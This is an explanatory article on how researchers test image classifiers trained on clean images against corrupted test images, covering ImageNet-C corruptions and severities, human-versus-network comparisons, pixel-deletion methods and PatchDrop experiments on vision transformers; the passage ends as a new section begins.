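# Measuring how well image classifiers trained on clean data handle corrupted test images

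## What does it mean to train on clean images and test on corrupted ones?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "truck". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are layered mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers. A training procedure adjusts these numbers using a large collection of labelled pictures, the training set. The developer then runs the trained classifier on a separate collection, the test set, to measure its error rate, the share of pictures it labels incorrectly, or its accuracy, the share it labels correctly.

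Accuracy on a test set predicts performance on new pictures only if they resemble the training pictures, and often they don't. *Larger is not Better* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, gives the example of a diagnostic model that was trained on one hospital's images and may fail on another's. Such a mismatch between training and test data is called distribution shift.

A corruption test deliberately creates a distribution shift. The experimenter trains a classifier on ordinary images, damages the test images with blur, noise or missing areas in a way meant to leave the correct label unchanged, and measures how far accuracy falls. "Clean" means only that the experimenter has added no damage. A clean photograph may still be blurred because the photographer's hand shook, and training images scraped from the web can have much worse defects.

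Most of the experiments use one of a few public datasets. MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, in ten classes. The images are greyscale and measure 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, also in ten classes, six of animals and four of vehicles. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The usual version of ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs, which serve as the test set. Its 1,000 classes include over a hundred breeds of dog. The photographs vary in size, and most classifiers receive them scaled and cropped to about 224 by 224 pixels.

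### The four designs

Training images and test images can each be clean or corrupted, which makes four possible experiments.

| Training images | Test images | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Ordinary accuracy, on images like the training images |
| Clean | Corrupted | How well lessons from undamaged images carry over to damage the model never met |
| Corrupted | Clean | How much a model can learn from damaged examples |
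| Corrupted | Corrupted | With the same corruption in both: whether a model can learn to handle it. With different ones: whether practice on one helps with another |

The second design predates modern computer vision. In *Induction of Decision Trees* (1986), Quinlan built a decision tree (a classifier that asks a sequence of questions about an object's attributes) from uncorrupted records and tested it on records with randomly altered values. He likened this to forming a rule in the laboratory and applying it in the field. At high noise levels, this tree did worse than one built from similarly noisy records, and he concluded that cleaning the training data can make performance worse if the classifier will be used on noisy data.

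*Classification Algorithm Sensitivity to Training Data with Non Representative Attribute Noise* (Mannino, Yang and Ryu, 2007) gives advice closer to the opposite. It tested five algorithms on four sets of records, combining low and high training noise with low and high test noise, and found that too much training noise was generally a bigger concern than too little. The two findings may not conflict, because the paper reports that Quinlan's effect began at about 45% noise, and the noise in its own experiments stayed below a third.

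Neither study used images, but Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) tested all four designs on MNIST with small networks in *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*. They replaced each pixel with a random grey value at a probability set separately for training and test images. Networks trained on digits with about three quarters of the pixels replaced still classified clean digits with roughly 80–90% accuracy, although a person can hardly read such training images. When the test digits were also noisy, the best training noise level was close to the test noise level. Training on clean digits worked best for clean test digits but less well for noisy ones.

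The best noise level for training does not always exactly match the noise level in the test. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) presents similar grids for a two-dimensional toy dataset and for CIFAR-10. The best model had trained with somewhat more noise than the test contained when test noise was low, and with the same amount or less when test noise was high.

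### Why the test corruption stays out of training

Even if training on roughly the right noise works best, it makes sense to withhold that noise because matched training requires knowing the damage in advance. An experiment from 2018 showed how much matched training depends on that knowledge.

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained several networks from scratch on ImageNet photographs grouped into 16 everyday categories. Each network used the ResNet-50 design, a standard one for image networks at the time, and was trained on a single kind of distortion. Each outperformed human observers by a large margin on the distortion it was trained on. On other distortions, it did slightly better in a few cases and worse in others than a network trained only on ordinary colour images.

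The worst failure involved two kinds of noise that look much alike to a person. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise shifts every pixel by a random amount. A network trained on one of them scored close to chance on the other. Even networks trained on every distortion in the set except one of the two noises reached only about 11–14% accuracy on the noise left out, compared with 6.25% for guessing and above 70% for a network trained on that noise.

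Both 70% and 11–14% are accuracies under noise on the same kind of test image. The higher figure shows that the network and its training procedure can learn to handle this noise when given examples of it. Only the lower figure shows how well the network handles the noise without having trained on it. Geirhos and colleagues add that the space of possible distortions is unlimited, so nobody can train on all of them. Researchers still study networks trained on the distortion they are tested on. For example, *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) compares their behaviour with that of people.

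The 2018 experiment leaves open whether other kinds of training would carry over to new damage, and later work suggests that many do. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) added computer-generated pictures to the training set, many repainted in the styles of artworks. They reached 93.54% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of the CIFAR-10 test set. This result is informative because the training recipe did not copy the test.

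In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) set a training rule for ImageNet-C, their widely used corrupted copy of the ImageNet validation images. Researchers should not train a model on the benchmark's own corruption types, because they would then overestimate the model's robustness, and anyone who does so should disclose it. Training on other distortions, such as uniform noise, is allowed.

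Matched training can still be the right choice in practice. The operator of a fixed camera with a known sensor fault should train on that fault, and a test on the same fault would then measure what the operator cares about. Training on noisy images also helps when someone knows the type of noise but not its strength. In the MNIST experiments of Tahmassebpur and colleagues, a network trained with about 65% of the pixels replaced did best on average over all levels of test noise.

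### Corruption, adversarial and perturbation robustness

Hendrycks and Dietterich also supplied the definition that most later work uses. Let x be an image and y its correct label, drawn from the same source as the training data. Let f be the classifier, and let c be a corruption from some set C. Then

corruption robustness = the average, over corruptions c in C, of P( f(c(x)) = y ).

The definition measures how often a classifier still gives a random image its original label after the image is corrupted, averaged over the kinds of corruption. It weights each corruption by how often it occurs in the world. Those frequencies are uncertain, so the usual practice, which Siedel and colleagues call straightforward, is to average the accuracies on all the corrupted test sets with equal weight.

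Adversarial robustness replaces the average with a worst case. An opponent looks for a tiny change δ to the pixels, smaller than some budget b, that makes this particular classifier fail:

adversarial robustness = P( f(x + δ) = y for every δ smaller than b ).

Wang and colleagues point out that producing adversarial noise requires knowledge of a specific model, and that the noise is usually invisible to a person. Corruptions such as blur are visible and don't depend on the model, so every classifier under test receives the same corrupted images. A classifier can therefore do well on average and still do very badly in the worst case.

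Perturbation robustness drops the correct label altogether. For a set of small changes ε, it is

perturbation robustness = the average, over changes ε, of P( f(ε(x)) = f(x) ).

This measures only whether the answer stays the same, so a classifier that labelled every picture "bottle" would score 100%. Networks in 2019 scored well below that. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, changed its answer between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time as an image gradually changed scale. They also found that adding batch normalisation, a step that rescales the signals inside a network, to an older network called VGG-19 made it better on corrupted images but less stable under small changes.

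### What the design takes for granted

The formula for corruption robustness counts a prediction on a corrupted image as correct if it matches y, the label of the clean image. This is reasonable for mild blur but doubtful for the most severe corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe theirs as ranging "from negligible to pulverizing". If corruption removes every trace of a frog from a picture, it is unfair to expect the classifier to answer "frog", and the error rate partly measures how much of the image was destroyed.

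Human observers can help check whether a distorted image still contains enough information to label it. Geirhos and colleagues collected 82,880 judgements in a laboratory, flashing each image for 200 milliseconds, and found people more accurate than three well-known networks on nearly all of the distortions. When people label an image correctly, the information has clearly survived. Their errors don't prove that it is gone, because networks trained on a particular distortion outperformed people on it and must have found usable information in those images.

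The developer must also set every adjustable number in the model before testing it on corrupted images, and keep them all fixed during the test. Test-time adaptation deliberately breaks this condition by using the unlabelled test images to adjust a trained model. This may be sensible, but the score then measures the model and its adjustment procedure together, and it can depend on which other images are in the test.

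The remaining assumption, that the corruption was absent from training, is the hardest to verify, because a method can be tailored to the test corruptions even if it trains only on clean images. Some training objectives account mathematically for a particular kind of damage, such as deleted pixels, without using any damaged images. The test corruptions can also influence model selection, as when a developer trains ten classifiers on clean images and publishes the one that does best on the corrupted test set. To make this unnecessary, Hendrycks and Dietterich provide four extra corruption types for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and altered colour saturation.

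Models can also train on corrupted images and still meet new kinds of noise in the test. Siedel and colleagues include random noise among the training methods they compare, but leave out every noise type that occurs in the test sets. Even so, overlap between training and test corruptions is easy to miss. The same paper combines its main method with TrivialAugment, which applies a randomly chosen edit to each training image. The possible edits include changes of brightness and contrast, which are both on the CIFAR-10-C list, so at least those two corruptions are not entirely new to the model.

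### An example with 100 images

Suppose a classifier, trained on clean photographs, faces 100 test images three times: as they are, blurred, and with noise.

| Test images | Correct answers | Same answer as on the clean image |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90 | – |
| Blurred | 72 | 76 |
| Noisy | 48 | 50 |

The model's clean accuracy is 90%. Its corruption robustness, averaged over the two corruptions, is (72 + 48) / 2 = 60%, which is 30 percentage points lower. If blur were three times as common as noise in the intended use, the same model's weighted average would be 0.75 × 72 + 0.25 × 48 = 66%.

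The last column measures the stability of the answers, which averages to a different figure, (76 + 50) / 2 = 63%. The 76 stable answers under blur consist of 70 images labeled correctly both before and after blurring and six given the same wrong label both times. Two other images change from wrong to right, so they count as correct but unstable.

Suppose the classifier labels 44 of the 100 images correctly whichever of the two kinds of damage is applied. Its worst-case accuracy is then 44%, the result if an opponent chooses the more harmful kind for each image. This example illustrates only the arithmetic, because a real adversarial test searches through a vast number of tiny changes instead of two visible ones.

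Now the developer retrains the classifier with noisy copies of the training images. It gets 85 of the noisy test images right and still gets 72 of the blurred ones, so the average rises from 60% to 78.5%. All of the gain comes from noise, which is now in the training set. The classifier is no better on blur, the only corruption it wasn't trained on.

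## How are corrupted test images made?

Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C by writing 15 corruption functions, in four groups, and applying them to the 50,000 labeled images in the ImageNet validation set. Most of the functions imitate problems that can occur when a scene is photographed and the picture is stored.

| Group | Corruption types | What they imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light, the graininess of light itself, bit errors |
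| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | A lens out of focus, a frosted window, a moving camera, a camera rushing towards the object |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Snowfall, ice on a lens or window, fog, changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic, pixelation, JPEG | Poor lighting, stretching of small regions, an enlarged low-resolution picture, lossy compression |

Each of the 15 corruption functions has five strength settings, called severities, so every photograph has 75 corrupted versions. *Improving the robustness of ImageNet classifiers using elements of human visual cognition* (2019) reports a total of 3.75 million images.

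Real corruptions vary even at a fixed strength, so the functions include randomness where possible. For example, each image gets its own fog cloud. The software library YAMLE includes an adapted copy of the code. In that version, motion blur smears each picture at a random angle, and frost overlays a random piece of one of five photographs of ice. The contrast corruption is not random, so the same photograph and severity always give the same result.

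Hendrycks and Dietterich published the corrupted images as lightly compressed JPEG files. Their project page, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness (ICLR 2019)*, strongly recommends testing on these files instead of corrupting images again, so that everyone uses identical images. TensorFlow, a machine-learning framework, offers a program that rebuilds the set with fixed random numbers, so it produces the same images each time.

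The smaller versions, CIFAR-10-C and Tiny ImageNet-C, are made with the same functions at different settings. CIFAR-10-C uses the CIFAR-10 test images, and Tiny ImageNet-C uses 64-by-64-pixel images in 200 classes.

### What a model may train on

ImageNet-C is for testing only. Researchers should avoid its corruption types in training, or disclose that they used them. Otherwise, they may train models on the ImageNet training set and any other dataset, with the usual cropping and mirroring.

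Each of the four groups has one extra corruption type meant for tuning. Speckle noise tends to change bright pixels more than dark ones. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, spatter imitates rain or mud on the lens, and saturation makes colours stronger or weaker.

In practice, these four types are not always kept separate from the 15 meant for the final test. The stable-datasets software documentation, *cifar10 c*, lists all 19 types of CIFAR-10-C in a single test set. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a vision model's internal representations, likewise describes ImageNet-C as having 19 corruptions. An average over 19 types is not comparable with an average over 15, and a 19-type test includes corruptions that a developer may already have used to tune the model.

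### Three corruptions as formulas

In the formulas below, pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). A colour image has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue. Let x be a clean value and x′ the corrupted one. "Clip" means to set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

**Gaussian noise** changes each value x in the image to x′ = clip(x + σz), where z is a random number drawn separately for each value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

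The contrast corruption replaces each colour value x with x′ = clip(m + c(x − m)), where m is the average of that colour over the whole image, so a small c pulls every value towards the average.

Pixelation shrinks the image to a fraction p of its width and height, averaging each group of pixels that merge into one, then enlarges it to the original size without smoothing.

The settings in YAMLE's copy of the code depend on the size of the image:

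| Setting | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise σ, ImageNet size | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Noise σ, CIFAR size | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Contrast c, ImageNet size | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Contrast c, CIFAR size | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Pixelation p, ImageNet size | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Pixelation p, CIFAR size | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

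To see what these numbers do, take a grey image of four by four pixels in which every row reads 0.20, 0.40, 0.60, 0.80. Its average is 0.50. Suppose the random draws for the top row are 0.5, −1.2, 0.3 and 1.5. With the ImageNet settings, the top row becomes:

| Corruption | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Gaussian noise, severity 3 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
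| Gaussian noise, severity 5 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Contrast, severity 3 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Contrast, severity 5 | 0.485 | 0.495 | 0.505 | 0.515 |
| Pixelation, severity 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Pixelation, severity 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At severity 3, the noise has made the second pixel darker than the first and pushed the fourth to the maximum. The contrast function keeps the pixels in their original order of brightness. At severity 5, neighbouring pixels differ by only 0.01, which is two or three steps on the 256-step scale of an ordinary image file. A person would see almost flat grey, but a program could still stretch the values back to roughly what they were. Pixelation at severity 5 gives all four pixels the same value, so stretching can't restore the differences between them.

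### What a severity number means

Hendrycks and Dietterich give no rule for choosing the settings for each severity level, and levels 1 to 5 don't correspond to fixed amounts of damage. The strongest Gaussian noise at CIFAR size, 0.10, is weaker than severity 2 at ImageNet size, so "severity 5" results on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C are for different amounts of noise. The CIFAR noise may be weaker because an object in a 32-by-32 image covers few pixels, which leaves fewer to average the noise over.

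A higher severity number does not always mean a stronger version of the same change. In the code for the extra saturation corruption, severities 1 and 2 multiply the strength of the colours by 0.3 and 0.1, which makes the picture greyer. Severities 3 to 5 multiply it by 2, 5 and 20 at ImageNet size, which makes the colours garish. A model's accuracy could easily rise between severities 2 and 3.

The severity levels also differ in difficulty from one corruption type to another. AlexNet, a 2012 network that serves as the benchmark's baseline, mislabels 43.5% of clean images. Averaged over the five severities, its error rate is 56.5% on brightened images and 92.3% on images with impulse noise. To compensate, the benchmark's main score, mCE, divides a classifier's error on each corruption type by AlexNet's error on the same type.

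*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping the existing settings and measuring their effects. For each corruption and severity, the researchers compare the corrupted images with the clean originals using three standard measures. PSNR reflects the size of the pixel errors, SSIM reflects changes in structure, and LPIPS uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look. They found that the steps between ImageNet-C's severities are uneven, and that for some corruptions the measured damage doesn't rise steadily with the severity number.

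ImageNet-C and research on perceived image quality each have a function called "Gaussian blur". Image-quality datasets space their severities so that equal steps look like equal changes to a viewer, so the same severity number can mean a different amount of blur in the two functions.

Even a measured strength is a poor guide to how hard an image is to recognise. In the four-pixel example, contrast and pixelation at severity 5 have nearly equal average squared errors (0.045 and 0.050), but only the contrast change can be undone. Becker and colleagues therefore treat their measurements as descriptions of the distortion, not as predictions of its effect on a model.

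### Can people still recognise the object?

The direct way to check whether people can still recognize the object in a corrupted image is to show them the image. Hendrycks and Dietterich report no such test for ImageNet-C, so later users have had to judge for themselves. *SwordBench* leaves out severity 5 because it often hides the object.

In an earlier experiment, Dodge and Karam (2017) used human viewers to set the strength of the noise. They report in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* that people in preliminary tests still did well when the noise had a standard deviation of 100, so they extended the range to 200. On the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255, 100 corresponds to 0.39, almost exactly ImageNet-C's severity 5. The task was easier, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the judgement in *SwordBench*. Participants chose among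 ten dog breeds, could look for as long as they liked and could call up example pictures of each breed. People who recognise a noisy dalmatian under those conditions may still fail to pick it out from 1,000 classes.

Several experiments from this period compared people with networks on the same damaged images. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017), an early version of the 2018 study on distortions, tested five observers, one of them an author, on noisy images. Each observer saw 1,280 different images across eight noise levels. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patterned mask that limits further processing in the brain. The observer then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 categories. Three networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs classified images from the same pool.

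| | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with mild noise (width 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% |
| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% |

VGG-16 was more accurate than people on images without noise, but adding noise lowered its accuracy by 46 percentage points, compared with about five for people. Under heavy noise, AlexNet and GoogLeNet labeled almost every image "bottle".

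At 1% of the original contrast, however, VGG-16 still got 17.5% right, while people were at chance level, 6.25%. This fits the arithmetic above, since lowering contrast leaves small differences that a program can use but a person can't see.

In their dog experiment, Dodge and Karam also fine-tuned three existing networks by continuing their training on a mixture of clean and distorted dog images. Fine-tuning helped, but accuracy stayed well below that of the 15 participants. In a follow-up, *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?*, Dodge and Karam (2017) cut the viewing time to 100 milliseconds and tested eight participants on eight easily distinguished categories. The fine-tuned networks now came close to people at most levels of distortion but fell behind at the highest. In the same paper, they argued that the 2017 comparison by Geirhos and colleagues, which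 included no fine-tuned networks, gave people an unfair advantage because people may have seen distorted images before.

In both experiments, each image appeared first at its highest distortion. If the viewer named it correctly, the experimenters counted it as correct at all milder levels too; if not, they showed a milder version later. Someone guessing independently among ten breeds would get up to five tries per image, and so receive credit for about 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41% of the images at the mildest level. The networks went through the same procedure, but in the dog experiment the ones without fine-tuning mostly answered with one or two breeds at high distortion. Repeated guesses of the same breed gain less from extra tries, so the procedure may have favoured people somewhat.

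The 2018 study by Geirhos and colleagues found the reverse for distortions that the networks had trained on, with the networks beating people. The amount of training may explain much of the difference. Dodge and Karam fine-tuned on 250 photographs of dogs, while the 2018 networks learned from about a fifth of ImageNet, with new distortions throughout training. On prior experience, Geirhos and colleagues reply that people coped with the distortions in their experiments even though they had certainly never seen many of those exact distortions before.

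These comparisons cover network designs from 2012 to 2016, and networks have improved a good deal since. The leaderboard on the ImageNet-C project page, last updated in 2022, covers methods built on the ResNet-50 network. Plain ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7% (lower is better), and the best entry, which combines two kinds of data augmentation, has 53.6%. The leaderboard has no human score, so it doesn't show how much of the 2017 gap remains.

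### ImageNet-P and the flip rate

Hendrycks and Dietterich's companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, largely avoids unrecognisable images because its changes are tiny. It tests perturbation robustness, which is how stable a classifier's answer is under these changes. From each validation image, they made ten short sequences of more than 30 frames, one sequence for each kind of change. Six kinds are milder versions of ImageNet-C corruptions: Gaussian noise, shot noise, motion blur, zoom blur, snow and brightness. In the other four, the picture slides, rotates, tilts or changes scale.

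Except in the noise sequences, each frame is a slight alteration of the one before. A sliding picture, for instance, moves one pixel at a time. The score is the flip probability:

flip probability = (neighbouring pairs of frames with different answers) / (all neighbouring pairs).

A sequence of 31 frames has 30 neighbouring pairs. If a classifier correctly predicts "dog", switches to "wolf" and later returns to "dog", it has flipped twice, since the return to the correct label also counts. Its flip probability is 2/30, or 6.7%. ResNet-18's rate of 15.6% on scaling amounts to between four and five flips in a sequence of this length. The rate for AlexNet, an older network, was 23.5%, so ResNet-18's was about a third lower.

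For noise, the benchmark compares each noisy frame with the clean image instead of with a neighbouring frame, because every noisy frame is made afresh from the clean image and the frames have no natural order. AlexNet's prediction changed in 30.1% of these comparisons for shot noise, and in 4.9% of comparisons between neighbouring frames when brightness changed gradually.

The flip probability depends on the size of the steps as well as on the classifier. For a harder test, Hendrycks and Dietterich suggest comparing each frame with the one two places ahead. They also provide a score for applications that show people a list of five suggestions. It measures how much the order of a classifier's top five answers changes from frame to frame.

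### What later suites change

ImageNet-C's fog function adds a random cloud texture over the whole photograph regardless of distance, whereas real fog hides a far-off hill more than a nearby car. ImageNet-3DCC, a later suite, uses scene depth to make its corruptions more realistic. Wang and colleagues list depth-dependent fog among its 12 corruptions, along with separate blurs for near and far focus and for a camera moving sideways or forwards. The suite also includes corruptions that don't depend on depth, such as bit errors and video compression.

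Other test suites use different corruptions or combine them. ImageNet-C-bar has ten types chosen to look different from those in ImageNet-C. Continuously Changing Corruptions applies the ImageNet-C corruptions in pairs and gradually changes their severity, so it includes mixtures, such as fog with noise, that ImageNet-C doesn't test.

The 2026 taxonomy by Becker and colleagues reorganises existing corruptions without adding new ones. It sorts each by where in the making of an image the damage arises:

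- the environment, such as fog
- the sensor and optics, such as noise or a lens out of focus
- processing, such as colour errors or compression
- transfer and the wider system, such as faults in transmission or on a circuit board

A second label describes how the damage looks, with 11 options including noise, blur and occlusion. Combining cause and appearance gives 12 groups.

Blur shows why the cause of a corruption matters. Defocus blur depends on the object's distance and the lens settings, while motion blur depends on movement while the shutter is open. Smoothing by the camera's software is often uniform across the picture. ImageNet-C groups its kinds of blur together because they look alike, but Becker and colleagues warn that a model that withstands artificial Gaussian blur may still fail on blur from motion or poor focus.

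Becker and colleagues applied the sorting scheme to 59 corruption functions from three research traditions, using 5,000 photographs and five severities for each function. They tested object detectors, which locate objects as well as naming them, so the scores don't carry over directly to classifiers. The researchers acknowledge that some of the sorting is a matter of convention, because one kind of damage can have more than one cause.

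## How is robustness measured by removing parts of the image?

ImageNet-C has no corruption that hides part of an object and leaves the rest untouched. This often happens in practice, for example when a lamp post stands in front of a car or some of a camera's pixels stop working. A good ImageNet-C score does not reliably predict how well a model handles such cases, and some models with good scores do worse than others when squares cover parts of the image.

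Researchers also test classifiers by removing parts of the test images. Every pixel in an image must have a value, so the experimenter replaces the removed pixels with a fill value such as black or grey. The filled region makes the image harder to classify because it hides part of the object and adds a shape that never occurred in the training images.

### Deleting single pixels

The simplest test deletes features. A feature is one input value, here the brightness of one pixel, and deleting it usually means setting it to zero. *Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) gives the example of a digital camera that feeds a face recognition system. A few pixels may stop working over time, and a classifier that puts a large weight on one of them will lose accuracy.

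Their classifier separates two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. It multiplies each pixel value x_j by a weight w_j, adds up the products, and answers with the sign of the total, w·x. The margin, y(w·x), is positive when the answer is correct. Training penalises small margins through the hinge loss,

loss = max(0, 1 − y(w·x)),

which is zero once the margin reaches 1.

Now suppose an opponent who knows the weights may delete K pixels from every image. Pixel j contributes y·w_j·x_j to the margin, so the opponent does most harm by deleting the K pixels with the largest contributions. If s is the sum of those contributions, the loss rises to max(0, 1 − y(w·x) + s). Training looks for the weights that minimise

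½ × (sum of the squared weights) + C × (sum of the worst-case losses over all training images),

where the constant C sets how heavily the losses count. This is a minimax problem, because it minimises a loss that the opponent has already made as large as possible. Globerson and Roweis showed that it reduces to a quadratic program, a standard type of problem that existing software solves efficiently, and called their method FDROP. With K = 0 it is the ordinary linear support vector machine (SVM), a common classifier of the time.

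A small example shows what the opponent changes. Two classifiers see the same image of four pixels, and both reach a margin of 1.7.

| Contributions of the four pixels | Loss with all pixels | Loss after the worst single deletion | Average loss over the four possible deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 0.425 each | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both classifiers have zero loss on this image under ordinary training, but FDROP gives the second a lower loss than the first, because no single deletion can bring the second's margin below 1.

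Globerson and Roweis picked 12 pairs of handwritten MNIST digits, such as 4 and 9, on which an SVM had an error rate above 5%. They trained on 50 undamaged images per digit, used 200 more images for tuning and 300 for testing, and repeated the experiment with 20 random samples. They randomly deleted between 0 and 150 of the 784 pixels from each test digit, in steps of 25. FDROP's error rose more slowly than the SVM's as they deleted more pixels. They published the error rates only as a graph, whose error axis runs from 10% to 40%.

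For the digits 4 and 7 with 50 pixels deleted, raising K improved the results up to K = 25. Globerson and Roweis note that K needn't match the number of deleted pixels, because FDROP is trained against worst-case deletions, while the test deletes pixels at random. The black background adds to this mismatch, since about four fifths of the pixels in an MNIST image are already zero. Deleting 50 pixels at random therefore changes only about ten, while an adversary would delete 50 pixels from the digit itself. Random deletion is in effect salt-and-pepper noise with only the black pixels. MNIST-C, a later corrupted copy of the test digits, applies both the black and the white.

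### Preparing for the average deletion

A sensor that fails at random is less harmful than an opponent who chooses what to delete. *Marginalizing Corrupted Features* (van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues, 2014) therefore minimises the average loss over all possible deletions instead of the loss from the worst deletion. Adding many damaged copies of each training image approximates this average. The paper's method gives the result of adding infinitely many copies, without making any.

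The calculation is easiest for the squared loss, (w·x − y)². Suppose each pixel disappears with probability q, and the surviving pixels are brighter by a factor of 1/(1 − q), which keeps the average of each pixel unchanged. Then

average loss = (w·x − y)² + q/(1 − q) × (sum of all w_j²x_j²).

The added term penalises relying heavily on any one pixel. In the four-pixel example, the sum in brackets is 1.55 for the uneven classifier and 0.72 for the even one. For the logistic loss, which treats the output as a probability, the average has no such simple formula, and the method minimises an upper bound instead.

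The MNIST test was larger than the 2006 one. It used the full training set and all ten digits, and at the highest level of deletion it removed most of the pixels. With half of the test pixels deleted, the method improved performance by 40%, 47% and 60% for the squared, exponential and logistic losses, respectively. With the logistic loss, it also beat FDROP at every level of deletion, but with the other two losses it did so only when many pixels were deleted.

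van der Maaten and colleagues conclude that preparing for the average case is better than preparing for the worst. Their test leans towards that answer, because it deletes pixels at random. The winning classifier also uses a different loss function from FDROP. An opponent who chose the pixels might well reverse the order.

Both methods use only clean training images, but their objectives include a model of the damage. Both teams also chose their settings separately for each level of deletion, using held-out images with the same level of damage as the test images. The results therefore don't show how a classifier performs when its developer didn't anticipate missing pixels.

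### Choosing what to remove

Later experiments remove larger pieces as well as single pixels.

| What the experimenter removes | What varies | What usually survives |
|---|---|---|
| Random single pixels | Share of pixels | A thin sample of every part of the picture |
| One solid block | Size and position | Everything outside the block, undamaged |
| A border | Width | The centre, where photographers tend to place the object |
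| Random patches of a grid | Share and size of the patches | Small intact pieces from all over the picture |
| Patches that show the object | Share of the object | The background and scraps of the object |
| Patches that show the background | Share of the background | The object without its surroundings |

The share of pixels removed can be a misleading measure of difficulty. A black frame four pixels wide covers 49% of an MNIST image but hardly changes it, because the background is already black and the makers of the dataset fitted each digit into a 20-by-20 box near the centre. A black block of the same area in the middle would hide nearly all of the digit.

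Researchers usually repeat the test at many levels of removal, from 0 to 100% of the image, and plot accuracy against the share removed. The curve starts at the model's accuracy on clean images and ends near chance. A classifier that needs only fragments of the image stays accurate until almost all of it is gone, while a less robust one loses much of its accuracy when only a small share is removed.

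### PatchDrop

The best-known curves of this kind compare convolutional networks with vision transformers. A convolutional network, such as ResNet-50, slides small filters across the image, so its early layers combine only neighbouring pixels. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a token. Every layer, including the first, can combine information from all the tokens.

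In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) tested both designs with a procedure they named PatchDrop. They divided each ImageNet validation image into a 14 by 14 grid of patches, each 16 by 16 pixels, and set every pixel in some of the patches to zero. Dropping 100 of the 196 patches removes 51% of the image.

They chose the patches in three ways:

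- **Random:** any patches, with accuracy averaged over five runs
- **Salient:** the patches with the most information about the foreground object
- **Non-salient:** the patches with the least such information

The attention pattern of DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels, was used to find the object. The salient and non-salient levels are percentages of this foreground information, not of the image area. Half of the information may be in a tenth of the pixels, so a point at 50% on a salient curve can't be compared directly with a point at 50% on a random one.

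With half of the patches dropped at random, ResNet-50 scored 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. DeiT-S, a vision transformer of about the same size, scored 70%. The larger DeiT-B scored 81.7% on whole images, 75.5% with half of the patches missing, and 37% with nine tenths missing, so its accuracy fell slowly until half were missing and much faster after that.

The transformers also outperformed the other models when the dropped patches showed mainly the object or mainly the background. For DeiT-B, Naseer and colleagues report accuracies of 68.1% and 71.3% at the 50% level of these two tests, but the caption contradicts itself on which accuracy belongs to which test.

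The test may favour transformers because the holes coincide exactly with the patches these networks divide the image into. Naseer and colleagues checked this by shifting the grid, changing its size and deleting single pixels. The transformers stayed ahead, although one of them, ViT-L, lost a good deal of accuracy when the grid was out of line with its patches. The gap narrowed with a coarse 4 by 4 grid, probably because such big squares often remove everything that identifies the object, leaving any network without a basis for its answer.

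The difference in training is a more serious problem, because the DeiT models were trained with heavy data augmentation and the ResNet-50 was not. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) removed this difference by training a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer on ImageNet with the same two simple augmentations, random cropping and mirroring. The transformer still kept its original answers far longer than the ResNet as patches were removed, so the network's design explains at least part of the gap.

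### Lost information or a strange-looking mask?

Missing information alone can hardly explain an accuracy of 0.1% when half the picture is still visible. People can recognise most objects from less of the picture, and so could DeiT-S.

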